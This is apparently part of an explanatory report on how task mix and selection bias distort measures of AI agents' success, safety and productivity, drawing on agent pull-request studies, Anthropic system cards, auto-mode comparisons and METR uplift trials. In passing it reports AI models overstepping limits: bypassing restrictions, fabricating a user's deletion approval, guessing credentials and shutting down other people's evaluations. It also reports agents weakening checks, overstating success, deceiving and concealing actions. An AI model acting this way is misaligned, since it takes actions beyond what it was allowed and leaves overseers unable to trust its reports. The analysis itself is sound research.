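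*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) also found that Codex mostly kept its lead when agents were compared on the same type of task. It had the highest acceptance rate for most types, and was the only agent above 80% on both new features and bug fixes.

### What the labels leave out

These results show that the type of task distorts the comparison very little. Difficulty could still distort it, since "bug fix" covers both a misspelt variable and a fault that takes a week to find. If programmers gave the harder bugs to the agent they trusted more, sorting by type would not reveal it. The same thing happens in the threshold example, where the harder and easier tasks all have the same label.

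How a type of task ranks by success rate depends on the projects studied. *On the Adoption of AI Coding Agents* (2026) examined projects that make mobile apps. On Android, maintainers accepted all requests that translated or adapted an app for another region and 75% of bug fixes, which made fixes one of the more successful types. In the broader collection of projects, fixes were among the least successful. For iPhone apps, the type of task made hardly any difference to acceptance.

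How easy a type of task appears also depends on which agents do it. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers the full collection that Yu and colleagues examined, from which Pinna and colleagues drew their sample. Projects merged 84% of documentation requests overall, but 75% of those from Claude Code, 71% from Devin and 61% from Copilot. The overall figure is higher than all three because Codex, whose requests were merged more often, supplied almost two thirds of the collection. The 84% therefore partly reflects how well Codex did, as well as how easy documentation is.

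The ranking of agents depended more clearly on which pull requests were counted than on the type of task. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* used the full collection and found that Copilot had the lowest merge rates of the five agents, with only 38% for new features. Pinna and colleagues put Copilot more than six points ahead of Devin, but they counted only closed requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on. This excluded the open drafts that lower Copilot's merge rate.

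That filter also left only 2,002 of Codex's 21,799 requests. Some of the others were in projects with unsuitable licences, but many may have been changes that a maintainer merged without commenting. If people comment less on the work of an agent they trust, a rule that requires a comment will remove more of that agent's successes. Among the remaining requests, Copilot's averaged 4.94 reviews each and Codex's 1.39, which could mean that Copilot's changes were more complicated, that the projects had stricter rules, or that maintainers trusted Codex more.

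## How task choice distorts safety records

A success rate counts every failure equally, but deleting a company's customer records does far more damage than getting a date wrong in a draft. A measure of safety must therefore account for the stakes. People may give a system they trust tasks with higher stakes, as well as harder ones, so it can do more harm in total than a less trusted system even if it fails less often at every kind of task.

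### Expected harm

Expected harm is the average amount of harm a system would do if it handled the same set of tasks many times:

expected harm = sum over kinds of task of (number of tasks × failure rate × harm per failure)

Suppose a firm gives an assistant 1,000 tasks a month, of which 10 are high-stakes. The assistant fails at 2% of tasks, whether ordinary or high-stakes. A failure causes 1 unit of harm on an ordinary task and 100 units on a high-stakes one. The firm then gets a new version that fails half as often, and the staff trust it enough that 100 of the 1,000 tasks they give it are high-stakes.

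| | Ordinary tasks | High-stakes tasks | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, old mix | 990 × 2% × 1 = 19.8 | 10 × 2% × 100 = 20 | 39.8 |
| New version, old mix | 990 × 1% × 1 = 9.9 | 10 × 1% × 100 = 10 | 19.9 |
| New version, new mix | 900 × 1% × 1 = 9 | 100 × 1% × 100 = 100 | 109 |

The new version would have halved the harm on the old mix of tasks, but on the tasks it actually receives, the harm nearly triples. It does more harm than the old version once it gets more than 30 high-stakes tasks a month. With 100 such tasks, its failure rate would have to fall to about 0.37%, less than a fifth of the old version's, to keep total harm at 39.8.

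A manager who counted all failures would see an improvement, because the expected number falls from 20 to 10. Counting only high-stakes failures would correctly show that the new version has more of them, but only slowly. The chance of at least one such failure in a given month is 18% for the old version and 63% for the new one, so a month without a serious accident is weak evidence about either.

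Lighter supervision can have the same effect without any change in the tasks. If the staff caught 80% of the old version's failures in time but only 40% of the new version's, the harm would rise by half even though the failure rate had halved.

The firm isn't always worse off when the assistant causes more harm. If employees used to do the 90 extra high-stakes tasks and failed at 2% of them, those tasks caused 180 units of harm, compared with 90 now. The firm would then be safer, even though the assistant's record got worse. If nobody would have done the tasks otherwise, the 90 units are new harm, which the firm has to weigh against the value of the work.

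### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made a similar argument about its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026), which reports its safety tests, calls it the company's best-aligned model so far "on essentially every dimension we can measure". Alignment here means how closely a model's behaviour follows its developers' intentions. Yet Anthropic believed the model "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it had released.

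Anthropic explains this by comparing the model to a mountain guide. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice. People hire the experienced guide for harder climbs, and that guide can take them to the most remote and dangerous areas, which can add more risk than the guide's caution removes.

Part of the argument would hold even if people gave the new model the same work as the old one. A more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves, especially one as good at breaking into computer systems as Mythos Preview. It may also solve problems in ways that a casual observer finds hard to follow. The rest of the argument depends on how people use the model. A model that usually works well is more useful with more autonomy and wider access, which gives people what Anthropic calls "a natural incentive" to oversee it less closely. Anthropic's own staff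 had come to use Mythos Preview broadly, often with wider access and less frequent human involvement than earlier models had.

An AI system's mistakes can do more harm when it can run commands itself. In one incident, a researcher asked an early version of the model to stop a single evaluation running on a server. The model shut down all similar evaluations, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. An assistant that could only suggest commands could have made the same mistake, but a person would have had a chance to notice before anything stopped.

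Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on the same day, also ties risk to use. It assesses the risk that a model might misuse its access inside an organisation, for example by tampering with safety research. Anthropic judges this very unlikely if models can't do complex technical work reliably and people closely review their work, but more likely if models routinely do major technical work with little oversight, as a senior employee might. Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview, which staff used more autonomously than any earlier model, as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

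### How much of the argument is measurement

In Anthropic's adversarial tests, Mythos Preview went along with attempts at misuse less than half as often as its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, and deceptive behaviour also fell by more than half. Every assessment that measured the model's tendencies separately from its abilities indicated lower risk than with Opus 4.6.

The claim of greater total risk relies much more on judgement. Anthropic gives no figures for how many high-stakes tasks each model received or how closely people supervised them, so nobody can fill in the table of expected harm for the two models. It reports a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all involving early versions of Mythos Preview, but gives no matching count for Opus 4.6. Anthropic changed the training several times in response to these incidents. It had also improved its monitoring since releasing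 Opus 4.6, so it would probably have found more incidents with Mythos Preview even if the two models had behaved identically.

There is better evidence that tests and real use involve different tasks. Before letting staff use Mythos Preview widely in coding tools, Anthropic spent 24 hours testing it for dangerous behaviour. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use. It occurred during long sessions on networked computers, which Anthropic had difficulty imitating in its automated tests. The model most often tried to get around restrictions when it lacked access it needed or when a fault blocked its work. A team that gives a model long, complicated jobs will probably run into such obstacles more often than one that asks it for short answers.

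Later models show that better alignment and greater capability don't always go together. In its automated audit of behaviour, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was its most aligned model yet, ahead of Mythos 5. The more capable Mythos 5.1 then did slightly worse than Opus 5 on the audit. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, not because it had measured more harm in use. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with the "low" rating for the next model.

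### Incidents per completion, session or hour

A company can control for usage by dividing incidents by some measure of activity, but the result depends on the measure it chooses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Fable 5.1 worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions (single model outputs) that Anthropic monitored internally. In one case, a system required the user's explicit approval before deleting anything, and the model supplied a quotation giving approval that the user had never written.

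Researchers who examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions in 2026 reported much higher figures. In one public collection, they found that 1.9% of sessions included a severe case of an agent weakening or bypassing checks on its work, and 1.8% included a severe case of an agent overstating its success.

The 1.9% figure is at least 190 times Anthropic's, but the difference in units could explain the whole gap. An agent produces a new completion each time it decides what to do next, so one session can contain hundreds. If each completion independently had a 0.01% chance of an incident, a session of about 190 completions would have a 1.9% chance of containing at least one. If incidents instead came in groups of five, because a blocked agent keeps trying, a session would need about 950 completions to reach the same chance.

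The two figures would measure different things even if they used the same unit. Anthropic counted attempts to get around restrictions, while the other researchers used their own definitions of weakened checks and severe cases. Anthropic's traffic included test transcripts as well as real work. In the other data, many sessions had no review process for an agent to evade. One user, whose projects had detailed review rules, accounted for almost half of the severe cases of evasion. A few more users like that would have raised the rate considerably without any change in the agents.

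The unit can also reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose people use assistant A for short jobs and trust assistant B with long ones:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Completions | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Hours of work | 250 | 2,000 |
| Incidents | 10 | 40 |
| Incidents per 100 sessions | 1 | 4 |
| Incidents per 10,000 completions | 5 | 2 |
| Incidents per 100 hours | 4 | 2 |

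B looks four times as dangerous as A per session, but safer per completion and per hour. The rate per session helps someone decide whether to leave a typical B session unattended. Someone choosing an assistant for a particular job would do better to compare how many incidents each would cause in finishing it. None of the three rates shows this, because A and B did different jobs.

Companies often mix units within a single document. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports attempts to conceal forbidden actions in under 0.001% of interactions in internal testing, and in fewer than one in a million transcripts in its automated monitoring of Claude Code. These figures are compatible even though the first limit is ten times the second, because both are upper limits and they cover different units and different activity.

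### The same model on different tasks

Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.1 show how much the task mix can matter when the model stays the same. One classifier looked for training episodes in which the model used or searched for login details it should not have had. A separate test gave the model office-style computer tasks behind a login screen, but no password.

| Tasks | Share with credential misuse or guessing |
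|---|---|
| A fixed set of older training environments | None |
| All training environments, including newer ones | 0.43% |
| Tests with a login screen and no password | 100% |

The first two rows use the same classifier, so the difference between them comes from the tasks. The last row uses a broader definition that includes just guessing a password, and its tests were designed to provoke the behaviour, after Anthropic discovered that a small part of the training had accidentally rewarded guessing. The model would look harmless if a company quoted only the first row and reckless if it quoted only the last. A useful estimate for real work would have to include how often users send the model to a login screen without a password.

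Developers chose the tasks in these tests, but decisions about access can have a similar effect once a model is in use. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards that block some high-risk biology and cybersecurity work. Approved users can do that work with Mythos. Any difference between their safety records would therefore come from the safeguards, the users or the tasks.

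Trends over time have the same weakness. Anthropic thinks Fable 5.1 may misrepresent users' intentions to other agents slightly more often than Mythos 5 did. But it adds that the change could be due to new safeguards and new instructions for those agents rather than to the model.

### Manual and automatic approval

A comparison of two ways of supervising Claude Code has several of these problems. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a ten-point scale, the level of deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

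Auto mode was not yet the default, so most people who used it had presumably chosen it or worked for a company that had. They may have used it for experiments and kept manual approval for changes to live systems, which is close to what Anthropic recommends. Manual sessions would then have had more opportunities for serious harm, and auto mode would look safer than it is. Alternatively, people who trusted Claude enough to use auto mode may have given it bigger jobs with wider access, in which case the comparison understates the benefit of auto mode.

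"Manual approval" also covers sessions in which some actions ran without anyone approving them. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created rules letting certain commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to permit nearly anything. Auto mode ignores such broad rules and checks the commands anyway. The comparison may therefore fairly describe how people use manual approval, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if someone read every request.

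Anthropic's decision to study only flagged sessions creates a different problem. The percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged as well as on how many harmful ones there were. In this invented example, the two modes are equally dangerous:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sessions with serious harm, all flagged | 20 | 20 |
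| Harmless sessions flagged | 300 | 810 |
| Serious harm among flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

Auto mode may appear much safer only because the safety systems flag more of its harmless sessions, which could happen if auto mode sessions were longer and gave the systems more to react to. If the systems flagged fewer harmless sessions in auto mode instead, the real difference between the modes would be larger than the published one. Anthropic's account does not include the number of sessions in each mode or the share that were flagged, so readers cannot tell whether either happened. The sample also includes only accounts whose owners had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

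Vague instructions could distort the grading too. If a user says "clean up the old records" and the agent deletes live data, a grader may count the harm as unrequested. If the user had named the table, the same deletion could count as requested. If people write less when they trust an agent more, graders would count more unrequested harm in sessions in the more trusted mode, even if the agent took the same actions.

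Other evidence does suggest that auto mode prevents some harm. The experiment with 1,053 paid testers supports this conclusion, but it does not establish a ratio for real work. The classifier's error rate also depends on what it is tested on. In a separate trial by the safety company Apollo Research, the classifier missed 12% of a set of artificial attacks, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic warns that the 7% does not apply to ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

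Repeating the comparison would not resolve the question, because the new default has changed who uses each mode. People who never touch their settings now mostly get auto mode, while those who remain on manual approval are more likely to have chosen it. The gap could therefore widen or narrow even if both modes worked as before.

### When easier tasks make a system look safe

When staff are cautious with an assistant, it can look safer than it is, just as it can look more dangerous than it is when they trust it. If wary staff gave an assistant 1,000 ordinary tasks and no high-stakes ones, it could fail at 4% of them and do 40 units of harm. The earlier assistant failed half as often but did almost as much harm, 39.8 units, because ten of its tasks were high-stakes.

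Cars with driver assistance are a well-known example. These systems steer and control speed while a person supervises, and drivers have used them mostly on motorways. Motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets because they have no junctions, pedestrians or oncoming traffic. The invented rates below are for crashes per million miles:

| | Motorway | City streets | Share of miles on motorways | Overall |
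|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person driving alone | 1.0 | 4.0 | 40% | 2.80 |
| With driver assistance | 1.1 | 4.4 | 90% | 1.43 |

Assistance makes crashes 10% more frequent on both kinds of road, but the overall crash rate is 49% lower with it than without it. A manufacturer could publish accurate overall figures and still mislead buyers.

The transport researcher Noah Goodall examined this problem in Tesla's published crash rates for its Autopilot system. After he adjusted for road type and driver age, the large advantage in the published figures disappeared. Crash rates vary with age, and the people who buy a particular car are not a random sample of drivers. Goodall had to combine Tesla's summary figures with data from other sources, so his result is better evidence that the original comparison was misleading than that Autopilot was dangerous.

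Drivers can also switch assistance off when conditions become difficult. Miles driven in heavy rain or through confusing roadworks then count as manual driving. Sorting miles by road type does not remove this difference, just as sorting pull requests by type does not separate easy bugs from hard ones.

Waymo's driverless taxis have no driver at the wheel who can take over, so this kind of selection is less of a problem, though the company still decides where and when the cars operate. Researchers at Waymo have compared the taxis' crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities, weighting the human figures towards the areas where the taxis drive most. This weighting can favour Waymo, because a citywide average for human drivers is too strict a standard if the taxis drive mostly on busy central streets, where people also crash more often. Weighting by location doesn't correct for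 differences in recording, because people often don't report minor crashes, while a driverless car's sensors record even a light bump.

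## Task selection inside productivity experiments

Randomised trials are the usual way to avoid selection effects. If tasks are randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, people's trust in it cannot influence which group a task joins. But randomisation covers only the tasks that people submit. When participants choose their own tasks and hold back those they would hate to do without AI, the trial's result can be accurate for the submitted tasks but misleading about people's work as a whole.

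METR encountered this problem when it studied experienced programmers to measure uplift, which is how much AI help changes a person's speed or success.

### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who contributed regularly to large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. METR paid the developers $150 an hour to complete a total of 246 tasks of their own, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each.

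Each developer listed the tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. Only then did a simulated coin toss decide whether AI was allowed. If it was, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers then estimated the effect of AI on working time:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

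Allowing AI increased the time tasks took by an estimated 19%, with a confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 2% to 39%. Before adjustment, tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer, but slightly harder tasks had landed in that group by chance, and the researchers used the developers' own estimates to correct for this.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

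This result is dated because the tools tested were from the first half of 2025 and were far weaker than today's. The participants also knew their code unusually well. Anthropic noted that the conditions METR linked to the slowdown, such as large and familiar codebases, closely matched the kinds of work its own staff chose not to delegate.

Becker and colleagues recognised that heavy users of AI might have been less likely to join the trial. They asked developers to keep tasks under two hours or split up longer ones, which limited the kinds of work in the trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant found it plausible that AI had slowed developers on "a selected kind of tasks" but worried that readers would draw broader conclusions.

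Still, developers had little reason to withhold tasks from the experiment. They expected AI to save about a quarter of their time, so if they were randomly assigned to do a two-hour task without AI, they would expect to lose only half an hour.

### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were becoming common. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined. Together they supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported the results in February 2026:

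| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. Some people still cited the follow-up as evidence of an 18% productivity boost, a misreading that the blog post *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) corrects. The 18% comes from only ten of the 57 developers.

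METR (2026) judged the data an unreliable guide to the effect of AI, mainly because people had become less willing to work without it. Based on conversations with participants, METR thought AI probably helped developers more than it had a year earlier, but it called the trial "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

### Who joined and what they submitted

Selection began with recruitment. A growing share of developers told METR that they would not want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they chose themselves. One of the original developers was "torn" when METR invited them back, because they wanted to help update the findings but also "really like using AI". The trial therefore tended to miss the people who expected the most from AI.

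People who did join could still keep tasks out of the trial. In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of developers said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

These developers acted on what they believed AI could do for them, as people do when they decide what to delegate at work. But tasks withheld from a trial are missing from its data altogether, whereas in ordinary use they would appear in the AI's record.

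METR's cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably made the selection worse. Suppose a developer values her time at $80 an hour and has a task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. If the coin flip assigns the task to the no-AI condition, she works 18 extra hours. METR pays her $900 for those hours, but they are worth $1,440 to her, so she is $540 worse off and has good reason to leave the task out. At $150 an hour she would earn $2,700 for the same hours and could submit the task without losing money.

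METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause of the increase in selection. However, expectations and pay changed together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed.

### Which tasks developers finished

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if the coin toss assigned it to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Such dropout can do more damage than withholding tasks because it happens after the coin toss and so can make the two groups different. Withholding changes which tasks the result applies to, but the groups remain comparable.

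Suppose four tasks take 2, 2, 4 and 12 hours without AI, an average of five hours. Four similar tasks take an average of four hours with AI, so AI really saves 20% of the time. If the developer gives up on the 12-hour task, the average without AI falls to 2 hours 40 minutes, and AI appears to make the work take 50% longer. Correcting for the developer's estimates would remove some of this error, but only if the developer had foreseen that the task would be long.

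In the 2025 trial, Becker and colleagues checked for this problem and found little sign of it. Developers who had not accidentally dropped any tasks slowed down by a similar amount, and the tasks that others dropped on purpose did not look unusual.

Agents also made working time harder to record. Developers often did something unrelated while an agent worked, and some told METR they found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. A trial that times one task after another can miss the benefit of running several agents at once.

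In a separate analysis of its own staff's work in January 2026, METR (2026) found that the person with the largest estimated time saving ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the other six averaged from about 1.05 to 1.5. That person may have had work that suited AI, so running agents in parallel might not explain the saving.

### Ten tasks, three of them missing

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. She submits seven to the experiment, on which AI saves 10% of the time, and withholds three, on which it would save 70%. The experiment would measure a 10% saving, but the saving across all ten tasks would be 28%.

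| | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven submitted tasks | 70 | 63 | 10% |
| Three withheld tasks | 30 | 9 | 70% |
| All ten tasks | 100 | 72 | 28% |

The trial's estimate of the saving is 10%, but the true figure for her work is 28%. Recruiting a thousand more developers like her would narrow the confidence interval around 10% without bringing the estimate any closer to 28%.

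The true saving is a weighted average, like the overall success rates. The weights here are the hours each group of tasks would take without AI.

METR's figure of 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld some tasks, not the share of tasks withheld. If 40% of developers each withheld a fifth of their tasks, only 8% of all tasks would be missing. If AI saved 70% of the time on those tasks and 4% on the rest, the overall saving would be about 9%. METR also believes selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error. But this calculation leaves out the people who refused to join the experiment, who might have saved much more time on most of their work.

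This error could grow as AI improves. Suppose a new model saves 90% on five of the ten tasks, and the developer now withholds all five from the trial. If the saving on the other five is still 10%, the true saving rises from 28% to 50%, but the trial still measures 10%. A series of such trials could make it look as if AI had stopped improving, even while people were becoming unwilling to work without it.

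### Reasons the bias could run the other way

METR thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds. This assumes that developers know where AI helps them, which the 2025 trial gives some reason to doubt, because its participants expected AI to save them time and it slowed them down. In the example, if AI saved no time on the three withheld tasks, the true saving would be 7%, and the estimate of 10% would be too high.

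The pay cut could also have changed who took part in a way that made AI look more useful. Experienced developers with well-paid alternatives had the most reason to turn down $50 an hour. In 2025, AI had slowed developers more on the tasks they knew best, so a trial that lost its most expert participants might find a larger benefit. But the new participants had a smaller estimated time saving than the returning developers, even though they worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones where AI should have been more useful. The intervals overlap so much that this difference may be due to chance.

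Developers may have abandoned some AI-assisted tasks too. If they gave up when an agent had made a mess of the code, the slowest attempts with AI would be missing from the results. METR does not report that this happened.

Differences in the quality of the work could bias the result in either direction. Some developers told METR that they produced different amounts of documentation or testing depending on whether they could use AI. If they did less with AI, part of the time saved came from doing less work, and if they did more, the trial understated AI's benefit. In 2025, developers had written 47% more lines of code per hour of expected work when AI was allowed, but extra lines can be either useful tests or padding.

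The evidence for an underestimate is stronger. Developers told METR that they had withheld tasks because they wanted to use AI on them, while most of the arguments for an overestimate are about what might have happened.

### How the saving varied

METR published the data, so others could look for signs of this selection. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, combined the returning and new developers and estimated an overall time saving of 6%. The estimated saving was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted, before the coin toss, that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others.

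So developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, which supports METR's view that the withheld tasks would have shown larger savings. The support is weak, though. TFD gave no confidence intervals and chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger gap. The tasks above the cut-off also tend to be longer, so length rather than good judgement could explain some of the difference.

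The saving from AI also varied between developers. In a model that allowed for this variation, the average saving was 7% and the largest was 25%. TFD used these differences to adjust roughly for selection, assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable cases in the data. This raised the estimated saving to 20%. The assumptions were deliberately chosen to favour a high figure, and TFD did not present 20% as a best guess.

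The trial data are not enough to determine the true saving, because they exclude the most extreme tasks. If AI saves 5% on the seven submitted tasks in the earlier example and 12% on the three withheld ones, the true saving is about 7%. If AI instead saves 90% on the withheld tasks, as it would on a task that takes two hours with AI and 20 hours without, the true saving is just over 30%.

### Work that nobody would have done by hand

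The withheld tasks were already on the developers' lists, but AI also leads people to take on work they would otherwise have skipped. Anthropic's staff said they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. Anthropic also found in its usage data that 8.6% of Claude Code tasks fixed "papercuts", small annoyances that people normally put off.

In METR's analysis of its own staff, one person reviewed eight of their own pull requests and judged that they would not have done 3.5 of them without AI. Those 3.5 accounted for about 47% of the time all eight would have taken by hand.

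Work that people would not have done without AI is hard to value. Suppose an engineer spends an hour using AI to build a dashboard that would have taken her 30 hours without it. She would never have spent 30 hours on a dashboard, so she has gained a dashboard for an hour's work, but she has not saved 29 hours.

In a note on this problem, METR (2026) compares two lists of tasks. The old list is what a person would do in a day without AI, and the new list is what she does once she has it. Each gives its own measure of uplift:

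uplift = time the list takes without AI ÷ time the same list takes with AI

METR gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day. Without AI, each document or pull request takes her an hour, and she does four of each. AI halves the time for a pull request but does not help with documents. She still spends half her day on each type of task, so she now completes four documents and eight pull requests.

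| | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old list: 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 8 | 6 | 33% |
| New list: 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 12 | 8 | 50% |

The increase in the value of her work should lie between these figures. With AI, she could finish the old list in six hours and use the other two to do a third more of everything. She preferred a different mix, which is presumably worth at least as much, so her gain is at least 33%. The new list would have taken her 12 hours without AI. Given 12 hours, she could have done that list or something she valued more, so AI has helped her no more than a 50% longer working day would have, and her gain is at most 50%.

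The exact figure depends on how well one kind of work can replace the other. If the value of her day is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, a gain of 41%.

The range widens as AI gets better at particular tasks. In METR's second example, AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one. The uplift is 67% on the old task list and 200% on the new one, while the value of the work rises by 124%. Two researchers could therefore time the same engineer accurately and reach estimates of the benefit that differ by a factor of three.

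Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove that the value lies between the two measures under certain conditions, mainly that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much and that people divide their time in the best possible way. The second condition fails when people trust AI too much. Someone who wrongly believes that AI speeds up a task may spend more of her day on it and produce less value than the old list implies. METR acknowledges that such mistakes could reverse the order of the two measures.

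METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because it takes little effort with AI. *Formal Uplift* reports that one of its two authors began building personal apps once Claude could produce a working one from a single request. Each app would have taken months by hand, but the author had done almost no personal programming before, which suggests the apps were not worth much to them.

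A few such tasks can dominate an average. Suppose someone spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website 30 times as fast as she could by hand, and AI does not affect the rest of her work. Her uplift on the new list is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, so she appears to work 3.9 times as fast, although she has gained only a small website. For this reason, the research group Epoch AI treats its estimates of time saved on AI-assisted code as upper bounds.

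METR thinks the tasks in its two trials probably fell somewhere between the old and new lists. In the 2025 trial, developers did not seem to change what they worked on because of AI. In the follow-up, some said they had begun attempting tasks that suited agents. The second trial may therefore have lost some tasks on which AI was most useful and gained others that mattered less. If so, the two errors would partly cancel out.

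### Other trials and later results

Trials that count output have a similar problem. Becker and colleagues cite field studies in which AI raised measures such as lines of code or number of pull requests by 14% to 51%. AI can raise these counts by making code wordier or by encouraging people to split one job into several. This was less likely in the 2025 trial because developers defined each task before random assignment.

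Participants may also use AI on tasks they agreed to do without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that this is likely in online studies because AI tools are freely available. If AI cuts a ten-hour task to five hours, but participants secretly use it on 40% of the tasks they are supposed to do without it, the average time without AI appears to be eight hours, and the measured saving is 37.5% instead of 50%. Becker and colleagues checked screen recordings in 2025 and found only three cases of cheating in 54, but the temptation has grown as the tools have become more useful.

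METR has since relied more on other kinds of evidence. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median responses were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The direction of this gap is consistent with the two lists, and METR had expected it to be larger. But people are poor judges of their own speed, and the survey has its own selection problem, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

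Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to infer uplift from the amount of code people write. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives:

uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The exponent is the share of time spent on coding. In the model, each extra piece of code is worth less than the last, so eight times the code produces less than eight times the research. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. It would fall to around 2 if AI needed nearly twice as many lines to do the same job, and further if researchers wrote a lot of code that was barely useful. Kwa also notes that developers' preference for working with AI had ruled out a randomised trial to measure the effect directly.

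METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined progress across the whole company. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Measuring progress across a company avoids having to decide which employees' tasks to count. But there is no matching company without AI to compare it with, and the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

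Later that month, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) described a pilot in which all participants did the same task with one of two Claude models. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours. Nobody had to give up AI to take part, so the pilot measures the gain from a better model rather than the gain from having AI at all.

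## Adjusting usage statistics for the task mix

Most organisations that use AI have records of its work but no experimental data. They can still adjust the records for some of the differences between the tasks each system received. The adjustments range from simple arithmetic to statistical models, and all depend on how well the records describe the tasks.

### Standardisation

Standardisation recomputes each system's success rate as if all systems had received the same task mix:

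standardised rate = sum over kinds of task of (share in the common mix × the system's success rate on that kind)

In the opening example, assistant A succeeded at 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and assistant B at 95% and 60%. If half the tasks were easy and half were hard, the rates would be:

A: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%

B: 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%

B now leads by 7.5 points instead of trailing by 15, so the difference in task mix had moved the comparison by 22.5 points.

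In its June 2026 report, Anthropic measured how much Claude decides for itself on a five-point scale and found that Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher than conversations in chat and Cowork. About a third of the gap arose because people used the products for different kinds of output. The rest arose because people delegated more in Claude Code when producing the same kind of output. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so contained a single prompt.

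The analyst has to choose the common mix. B scores higher than A on any mix, but when each system is better at some types of task, the choice of mix can determine which scores higher overall. In the pull requests that Pinna and colleagues analysed, Codex did much better than Devin on bug fixes but slightly worse on tests. If the mix contained only these two types, Devin would score higher overall when tests made up more than 88% of the work. A firm choosing between agents should therefore use the mix of work it expects to give them.

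Analysts can also divide records by date. When Pinna and colleagues kept only the 11 weeks in which all five agents were active, Devin's acceptance rate rose from 61.6% to 68.0%. This put it level with Copilot, which it had trailed by more than six points.

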